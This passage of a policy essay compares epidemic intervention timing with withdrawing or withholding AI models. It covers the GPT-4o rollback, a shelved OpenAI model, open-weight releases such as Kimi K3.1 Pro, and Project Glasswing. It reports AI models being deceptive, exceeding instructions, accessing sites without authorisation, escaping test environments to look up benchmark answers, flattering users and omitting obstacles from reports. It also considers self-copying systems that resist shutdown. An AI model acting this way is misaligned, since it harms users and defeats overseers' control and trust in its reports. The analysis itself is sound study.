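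*Time-optimal vaccination in state-dependent SIR models* (2026) finds a similar result for vaccination. Under some conditions, delaying vaccination ends an outbreak 22 to 25% sooner, but mainly because the disease infects people before the vaccine reaches them. A policy can therefore be optimal for its stated aim and still do great harm. In this case, the delay raises peak infections from about 3% of the population to between 41 and 57%.

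*Optimal control for a SIR model with limited hospitalised patients* (2024) seeks to minimise total infections without overwhelming hospitals or exceeding an acceptable social cost. Its best plan is to wait at first, then hold infections at a level hospitals can manage, then impose a strict quarantine, and finally lift all restrictions.

The strength of a measure also matters, because a stronger one leaves more people susceptible when it ends. *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention* (Fujiwara, Onaga and colleagues, 2022) studied a disease with an R0 of 2 and a measure timed to start and end on the best dates. The peak was lowest when the measure reduced R0 only to about 1.23, so infections could still grow while it was in force.

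Evidence from the 1918 influenza pandemic is mixed. Di Lauro and colleagues cite research suggesting that some cities that introduced measures later had fewer deaths. Hollingsworth and colleagues cite other analyses in which later measures saved fewer lives among cities that waited until the epidemic had caused about 100 extra deaths per 100,000 people. The pattern was less clear among cities that acted earlier. These findings roughly match the models' predictions, but the cities also differed in how strict their measures were and how long they kept them.

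### Holding out for a vaccine

The case for waiting changes if a vaccine will arrive while the measure is still in force. Hollingsworth and colleagues examined measures that last until a vaccine becomes available six months into the epidemic. The goal is to keep symptomatic cases to 25% of the population, the share for whom the government has drugs. To do so, a measure must cut transmission by 32% if it starts immediately, 37% if it starts in week 6, and 49% if it starts in week 7.

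One simple measure of the social burden of restrictions is their length multiplied by the reduction in transmission. On that measure, waiting until week 6 lowers the burden by about 11% compared with starting at once, but waiting one more week raises it by about a quarter. Infections in this model double in a little over two days, so they grow almost ninefold in a week. The first six weeks of delay do little harm because the outbreak begins with a single person.

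But the weeks are counted from the first infection, which nobody observes. An authority that discovers the outbreak in week 5 has one week to prepare and would lose far more by acting a week late than it could gain by waiting.

### Stopping an outbreak at its source

In the SIR model, these temporary measures always leave some infections behind, because the infected share can keep shrinking but never reaches zero. In a real outbreak with ten infected people, all ten may recover without infecting anyone else, and then there is no second wave unless the disease returns from elsewhere. Fujiwara and colleagues accept, as an exception to their result, that a strong and early measure may eradicate the disease in a small population without imported cases.

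Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues (2005), in *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia*, tested containment on a much larger scale by simulating 85 million people in Thailand and the surrounding border areas, including their households, schools and workplaces. When simulated health workers detected a case, they gave antiviral drugs to 90% of the people living within 5 km. This could contain a new strain with an R0 of up to about 1.5. Restricting travel to and from the affected areas raised the limit to about 1.8.

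The simulated response began after 20 detected cases. Starting much sooner would be difficult, because authorities might need at least ten cases to be sure the virus had become better at spreading between people. Drugs then had to reach those at risk quickly, preferably within 48 hours of each new case. With an R0 of 1.5, the uncontrolled outbreak stayed mostly local for 30 days and spread across the country between days 60 and 90, after which containment was no longer realistic. When containment with drugs alone succeeded, the outbreak ended with fewer than 150 cases on average. Even a failed attempt could delay widespread transmission by a month or more, which would help vaccine manufacturers.

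The time limit also depends on the tools available. In a simulated rural population of 500,000, distributing drugs worked about equally well if it began 7, 14 or 21 days after the first detected case. It was less effective if it began at 28 days or later, when there were already 85 cases on average. Household quarantine became less effective from 42 days, when there were 313 cases. If health workers had vaccinated part of the population before the outbreak, even with a poorly matched vaccine, they had about another month to respond, and the response still worked fairly well if it began after 56 days, when there were 894 cases.

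In 2003, governments used such measures to cut the transmission of SARS by more than 70% and end its spread within weeks to months. Hollingsworth and colleagues note that SARS was easier to stop than influenza because people passed it on after their symptoms appeared and each generation of infection took longer. They add that the number of cases at the start was an important influence on how long the measures had to last. Starting containment early therefore makes it more likely to succeed and shortens the restrictions.

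### When sooner is better

Starting earlier is better when a measure can eliminate the disease, or when a government can keep the measure in place until the epidemic is over. In Hollingsworth and colleagues' model, a measure with no end date always prevents more infections the earlier it starts, although starting before week 5 adds little. Starting early is also safer when nobody knows how far the epidemic has spread, because the government can still respond to a second wave but cannot undo a peak that has already happened.

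The best time to start a measure that must end sooner depends on what will change in the meantime. Di Lauro and colleagues recommend starting early if better treatments, contact tracing or a vaccine are on the way. If nothing better is coming and the government can use the measure only once, they recommend waiting until more people are immune.

Waiting has this advantage because people infected during the delay become immune, which later helps to slow the epidemic. Most other compounding dangers produce no such protection, so if a one-year AI pause has a best starting date, it must be for a different reason.

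## AI services that their operator can still withdraw

The operator of a hosted AI model can switch it off or go back to an earlier version for all users at once, without anyone's cooperation. By contrast, a government that acts late in an epidemic has to change the behaviour of millions of people, many of whom have already passed the disease on. The operator loses the ability to withdraw the model if it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

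Withdrawing a service prevents all of its future harm, though it can't undo past harm. Suppose a faulty service would otherwise do the same amount of harm every week for a year. Withdrawing it after six weeks prevents 88% of the harm, and after six months still prevents half. In the earlier example of a harm that doubles every week, a six-week delay left only 36% to prevent. If the service is still gaining users, more of its harm lies in the future, so late withdrawal prevents an even larger share.

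### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, controls its whole fleet and decides which roads the cars may use. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101, a freeway in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The same day, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California.

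Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the order became public only on 17 November. This didn't change its effect, because only Waymo had to obey it, whereas a lockdown would have achieved nothing if nobody had heard of it.

Waymo withdrew only its freeway rides, the part of the service that had gone wrong. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets and to test its cars on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

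The construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to Waymo, so the ban was mainly meant to prevent future harm. Because one car's mistake does not make another's more likely, the danger grew only with the number of freeway trips. Waiting another week would have added roughly one more week of risk to road workers.

The intervention delay was six days counted from 5 November, but 177 days counted from 18 May, when Waymo cars were involved in similar incidents. The company had already faced a restriction and made corrections after the May incidents, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the November halt as its second of the year. The earlier halt evidently ended before the fault was gone, so it protected road workers only while it lasted. The new ban stays in force until Waymo shows the department that its corrections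 work.

An operator can also stop a service before knowing how to repair it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that by 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. Waymo can keep its own cars away from the conditions in which a fault appears, whereas a carmaker would have to ask thousands of owners to stop driving or to take care.

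Stopping the rides may also make passengers less safe. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. If that also holds on freeways, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis during the halt are at greater risk. This is a good reason to withdraw only the faulty part of a service, as Waymo did.

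### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval above all else, for instance by being overly flattering or agreeable. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. Noticing the fault took about three days, and fully withdrawing the update took another two.

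At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A virus that starts with one person and doubles every three days needs almost three months to infect that many. The update reached them in two days because they already used ChatGPT. A new fault in a widely used service starts at nearly its full size and then adds a similar amount of harm each day. If the rollout and the rollback each count as half a day, users had about four days' worth of full exposure, and another week would have nearly tripled that exposure. The stopgap reduced the harm of the last day or so.

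The harm may have compounded for some individuals, since a person whose delusion the model encourages may come back for more. A decision made on its advice may also be permanent. The rollback removed only the harm that the update had added. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the update made the problem much worse.

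OpenAI could have avoided the delay, since some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so asking users whether they liked the new version was a poor way to find the problem.

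### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, writes that the model showed a high level of deception and was ready to go beyond its assigned task without asking for further directions.

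Nobody outside OpenAI was using the model, so no public harm had accumulated and no customer lost anything they relied on. The decision prevented all the harm a release would have caused. It could not prevent harm during testing or internal use, when a model may already have access to real systems. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models a week earlier. It had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

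A company that delays releasing a model still needs internal safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated computer environments. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait was short. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. These results don't show how much safer the replacement is than the shelved model, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra instead.

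### When users depend on the service

A service can become harder to withdraw as people come to rely on it, even if withdrawal remains technically easy. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they missed its warmth. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The share was low partly because users without a subscription could no longer choose it. Even so, if ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, 0.1% would be 500,000 people.

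The April rollback was easier for users to accept, partly because it restored a version they already knew. In August, an unfamiliar model replaced one that had been in ChatGPT for 15 months. By February, users also knew the newer models. An operator can therefore make withdrawal less disruptive by giving notice and letting people try a replacement first, though there may be no time for either if a fault is dangerous.

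Heavy reliance by each user can make a service too disruptive to withdraw, but a large number of users alone does not. Suppose a faulty service does each user one unit of harm a month and would otherwise run for another year, and that losing it would cause each user five units of disruption. Withdrawing it prevents twelve units of harm per user and causes five. This holds for a thousand users or a billion, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of users. But if people come to rely on the service so heavily that losing it would cause each of them more than twelve units of disruption, withdrawal does more harm than good.

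Some evidence suggests that reliance deepens in this way. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Sycophancy makes the problem worse, since users may not want to lose a model that flatters them. The users most affected by the fault may therefore object most strongly to its removal.

### Whether adoption compounds

How much harm another month's delay adds depends on whether the number of users is still compounding or has levelled off. New AI products can grow fast. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

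We can't tell from a single total whether that growth compounds. Meta might be gaining a steady 7 million or so users a month by advertising Muse to people who already use its other products. If the total were doubling every month, it would exceed the combined population of the two countries, roughly 385 million, in less than six months. Setting up an account also takes much less commitment than letting an agent handle one's email every day.

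More established products are closer to their limits. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 could double only four times before they outnumbered the world's population. OpenAI's revenue, a rough guide to paid use, may already be levelling off. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that revenue had stayed at an annual rate of about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Customers may have moved to competitors, so total AI use could still be compounding.

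Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. They do expect capabilities to improve quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. If they are right, companies and public bodies will come to depend on new models gradually, and an operator that finds a fault within months can usually withdraw the model before many of them rely on it.

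Some organisations have changed faster than this view suggests. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines of code, in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. But engineers can test whether software works, and Kapoor and his co-authors themselves see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) supports their view. It reports a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools in which students seldom used the AI tutor they had been given.

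The argument is weakest for personal use, where no organisation has to change anything. The people who protested when GPT-4o was withdrawn had come to rely on it within 15 months, and Muse gained its first 10 million accounts in six weeks. Personal assistants will therefore probably become difficult to withdraw sooner than business software will.

### Making developers wait before release

The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) argues that requiring a waiting period between a model's completion and its release would backfire. The purpose of the wait is to find faults before anyone depends on the model. The preprint uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to analyze a case in which two companies are each developing an AI model.

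In Qi's model, quality improves with development time, but more and more slowly, and better models do less harm. The first company to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half. Income also loses value the later it arrives. Let V(t) be the present value of the whole market to a company that releases at time t. A company without competitors would release at the time M when V is highest. With a competitor, each company tries to release slightly before the other, until going first is worth no more than waiting and going second. That happens at the earlier time t at which

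αV(t) = (1 − α)V(M).

In Qi's numerical example, the first company gets 70% of the market. A company without competitors would release at time 2.40, with quality at 91% of its maximum. Competition brings the release forward to 0.38, when quality is 32%.

Qi then adds a compulsory wait of length D, during which regulators review the model and the company may not improve it. According to Qi, companies respond by submitting their models earlier by D, so the wait does not delay the release, which still happens at 0.38. With a wait of 0.19, half the original development time, they would submit at 0.19, and the quality of the released model would fall to 17%.

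But this conclusion does not follow from Qi's equations. The wait postpones both companies' income by the same amount, so it multiplies both sides of the equation by the same factor. Qi's proof divides that factor out, which leaves the original equation and its solution, 0.38. But the proof gives the submission time as 0.38 − D. In the correct solution, both companies submit at 0.38 and release at 0.57, with quality unchanged. In Qi's example, releasing at this quality does more harm than good, so postponing the release is a slight improvement.

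Qi's concern would be justified if the rule covered only one of the companies. If a developer must wait three months before release and a foreign rival does not, the developer has to stop improving its model three months before the rival does in order to release on the same day. A waiting period in a single country could therefore lower the quality of that country's models. China has required security assessments before release since August 2023, and Qi leaves open whether they have had this effect.

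Other assumptions favour Qi's conclusion. Qi accepts that a wait could improve quality if companies were allowed to keep working on their models during the review, and that a review might be worth the loss if it filtered out bad models. The assumption that better models do less harm is also doubtful, because longer development can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. According to Beaumont, GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this capability against unauthorised behaviour.

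Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, which a company cannot meet by submitting early. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was similar because it depended on test results, not a date. But Qi notes that European officials have struggled to write precise technical standards for the AI Act, and that a vague standard may become a delay in practice.

In the model, release is also final, but the operator of a hosted AI system can keep changing it. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year. A waiting period that applied to every change would need an exception for returning to an earlier version. Without one, a two-week wait would have forced OpenAI to leave the flattering version of GPT-4o in place until mid-May.

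## Publishing a model's weights

If a developer finds a dangerous fault after publishing a model's weights, it can withdraw its own service, but other people's copies will keep working. It can also release a corrected version, but anyone can keep the faulty one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer permanently loses by publishing: the ability to monitor for misuse, improve safeguards, choose who has access and withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's existing safeguards.

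Model weights are easy to copy. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the weights of Kimi K3, a very large open model, take up 1.5 terabytes. They fit on one hard drive and can be downloaded in a little over three hours on a one-gigabit connection. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still stop them from spreading, but could hardly verify that nobody had made further copies.

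Some protection remains after a model's weights are published, because few people own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Many will instead rent access from hosting companies, which can monitor their customers. This protection gradually weakens as smaller models improve. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards catch up to a frontier model's performance within a year.

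### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* described it as Kimi K3 with substantially more training and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot published them that day on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the extra training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised on. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

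It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task and succeeded if it could make the target run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score as 33.3%. The additional training would therefore have raised the score by about 57 points, and the removal reversed 9.5 points of that gain, or a sixth. The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would make little difference to an attacker who can choose among many flaws.

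Moonshot's result looks better in comparison with other open models. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The removal took Kimi K3.1 Pro from about five points above that score to about five points below it. On this measure, an attacker who already had V4.1-Flash gained nothing from the new release. This is a modest achievement, but it is close to Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing the frontier of hacking ability with its open models. The company also said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

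The removal had to come before publication. If Moonshot had published the stronger version first, replacing it with a weaker one would have left the stronger one in circulation. Removing training material may also have a more lasting effect than teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily. If the model never learned the skill, they would have to supply the missing training, which is possible but takes data and hardware.

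### The twelve days before publication

Until 4 November, Moonshot could still watch how customers used the model, let outsiders test it, and postpone or cancel the release of the weights. Cancelling on 3 November would have kept the weights private just as well as cancelling on 24 October. But retraining and retesting a model of this size to fix a serious problem might have taken more than twelve days, so finding one would probably have meant postponing the release.

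Moonshot had left a similar interval for Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of its target, whereas the best models did so in an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

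A week was therefore enough for a useful first assessment and left four days to act on it. But the testers could run only some of their evaluations, and other problems took longer to appear. In August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues later found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques still got past the safeguards most of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. A two-week delay for testing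 and strengthening safeguards does little good if the developer then publishes the weights on schedule regardless of the test results.

Governments would struggle to act that quickly. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, the week before the launch, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft controls were still open for public comment, and a rule that took effect after 4 November could not recall Kimi K3.1 Pro.

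### How far open models trail the frontier

When a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, the lag of open models gives a rough idea of how long it will take them to gain it too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached at least a given open model's score and the day that open model's weights became public, using an index that combines several tests. Epoch AI reports an average lag on its own index and has a separate index for hacking, which Barry applies to GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. AISI compares open and closed models on its own hacking tasks.

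| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Raschka | 4 November 2026 | General capability | 64 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
| AISI | January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
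| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Both of Raschka's figures are for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag grew by 29 days between them because no better open model was released in that time. Any such lag is shortest on the day of a release and then grows until the next one, so the average over time is longer than the figure at launch. Twelve of the original 64 days came from Moonshot's decision to hold back the weights.

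It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Among the launches that Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Epoch AI found that the general lag widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed. Barry's later figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the hacking lag widened again.

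The estimated lag between open and closed models depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

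The difference in ability between open and closed models can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If it doubled twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long, and defenders would face a bigger jump in ability with each new open model.

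### Using the gap to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that society should use this gap to prepare. Matching an existing capability becomes cheaper every year, so attempts to keep it in a few hands forever are likely to fail. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can strengthen their defences. AISI makes a similar point about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish, and gave access mainly to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that an open model with comparable abilities arrived within five months.

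On this view, holding back weights is worthwhile even if someone else will publish similar ones later, as long as people use the time to build defences. Suppose a defence takes nine months to build, and open models catch up with a frontier model six months after it appears. If work on the defence starts when the frontier model appears, society is exposed for three months. Each month that work starts late adds a month of exposure, and each month that developers hold back the weights removes one. Delay here causes a steady loss, unlike the sudden loss on the day of publication.

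One objection is that six months is too short for much of what society would need to do. Legislation such as the European Union's AI Act takes far longer. Nobody controls the length of the buffer either, because any one developer that reaches the frontier can end it for everyone by publishing its weights.

More fundamentally, some dangers may have no adequate defence. Software companies can repair flaws, often with the same AI tools that attackers use, but there may be no equivalent fix when a model helps someone cause a catastrophe. Barnett favours preventing such models from being trained, because controlling who runs a finished model is much harder. Without a defence, a buffer only postpones the harm, as a temporary epidemic measure does when no vaccine is on the way. Toner's argument is therefore most convincing for hacking, and it doesn't justify publishing every kind of model after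 a suitable wait.

### Whether copies compound

People can all download a published model from the same website, so the number of new copies depends on how many people want it rather than how many already have it. Downloads therefore need not compound, although word of mouth can make demand compound for a while, as with any product. For most controls on access, though, the first few copies matter far more than the next million, because any one of them can replace the original if the website removes it.

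Derived models are a greater concern. Anyone with the weights, the hardware and the expertise can train a model further and publish the result, which others can then build on. Moonshot developed Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 and raised the hacking score from 33.3% to 81% in about three months, even after removing the security material. Kimi K3's weights were already public, so other well-equipped organisations could have attempted something similar. A test before publication measures what a model can do at the time, which may be far less than what people will later make it do. The number of derived models can compound, but each large improvement needs new computing power and skilled work, which limits how fast the danger grows.

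Software that copied itself would be the closest parallel to an epidemic. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Their reproduction number would be the average number of working copies each copy made before someone stopped it. If that number were above 1, a late response would face many more copies than an early one. Barnett notes that such a system might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, but a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

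The published evidence does not show that this is happening. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, though only in controlled experiments, and reported no harmful spontaneous behaviour. Tests in 2026 were less reassuring. Besides Kimi K3's escape, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Sustained self-copying would require other abilities besides escaping a test. A very large model would also need to keep finding suitable hardware, and defenders could watch for this.

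### The case for publishing

Permanence is also an attraction of open weights. The users who lost GPT-4o could have kept an open model for as long as they liked. AISI adds that organisations can run open models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own needs and use them for safety research that requires access to the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's long hacking tests, a run cost about $85 with the closed models, compared with an estimated $46 with one open model and $1.19 with the other. Mozilla gives examples of tools that a commercial service might never have provided, such as speech models for Māori and an aid for diagnosing cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, especially those with older software that rarely gets a security review.

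Supporters of publication can also argue that each release adds little risk because attackers already have other models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the best closed models kept a clear advantage in the hardest tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's weak results to suggest that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

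This argument is weaker now than it was in July, because GLM-5.3 came much closer to the best closed models than Kimi K3 had. An attacker may also prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody can monitor to a stronger one whose operator can close the attacker's account. If every developer publishes a model only slightly more capable than the best open one, each release looks almost harmless, but the increases can add up to a large one, and no one can take any of the models back. Moonshot's rule of staying behind closed models limits each release, but the limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model.

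## Restricted release and the repair of software flaws

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can let a chosen group use the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the group can repair many of them before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Project Glasswing, a large practical test of Toner's adaptation buffer.

### Who got early access

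Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a "head start" for defenders. The first organisations with access were the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company added that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools.

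A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked cybersecurity requests and passed them to a different model. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, remained restricted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to open Mythos 5 to more vetted users but had no clear timeline.

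Anthropic could keep its own model restricted, but its partners' head start would end once another developer released a comparable one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A comparable open model arrived sooner, by early September, so the first partners had a head start of at most 22 weeks, and those that joined in June had at most 14.

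### The head start as a queue

Flaws wait in a queue between discovery and repair. Suppose defenders find flaws faster than they can repair them. Let F be the number of repairs they begin each week, H the length of the head start in weeks, and L the number of weeks from the start of a repair until users have installed it. The number of repairs in place before attackers catch up is then

F × (H − L),

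or zero if H is shorter than L. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a basis for estimating L. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and software companies usually wait about 45 days after releasing a patch before they publish the details, so that users have time to install it. Together these make about eight weeks. The two-week average presumably covers only finished repairs, so the true figure is probably longer.

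Suppose defenders find 150 flaws a week and repair 25, and the head start lasts 20 weeks. They find 3,000 flaws, but only 12 weeks' worth of repairs, or 300, are in place in time.

| Change to the example | Repairs in place in time |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Twice as many flaws found each week | 300 |
| Installation three weeks faster | 375 |
| Head start ten weeks longer | 550 |
| Twice as many repairs each week | 600 |

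Doubling the repair rate does as much good here as extending the head start by twelve weeks. If the head start were only ten weeks, just two of those weeks would produce repairs that arrive in time. Doubling the repair rate would then add 50 repairs, while ten more weeks would add 250. A longer head start is therefore most valuable, compared with faster repair, when the existing one is barely longer than the time a repair takes to reach users.

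Only faster repair can clear the queue, which in the example grows by 125 flaws a week. Clearing it after week 20 would take another 100 weeks, and no developer can count on rivals staying behind for that long. New code also adds flaws. If programmers introduced 30 a week while others repaired 25, the software would contain more flaws at the end of the head start than at the beginning, no matter how long it lasted.

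In this model, each week of delay means 25 fewer repairs, and the loss can be a large part of the benefit. If each repair takes eight weeks, Glasswing's first partners had about 14 useful weeks and the June group had about six, so the June group lost more than half of its useful time by joining eight weeks late. The formula counts all flaws equally, but if defenders repair the most dangerous ones first, the early weeks are worth more than the later ones.

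### How many flaws Glasswing repaired

The public figures cover only the flaws that Anthropic itself reported in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to a text copy of its public dashboard kept by Openwall (2026), a security website. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, with 629 patched. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23 a week.

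VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, was more critical. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found that Anthropic's public list of individual flaws marked only 217 as fixed. Citing the same review, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. By VulnCheck's count, the list had gained only 15 fixes since September, while the total number of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000.

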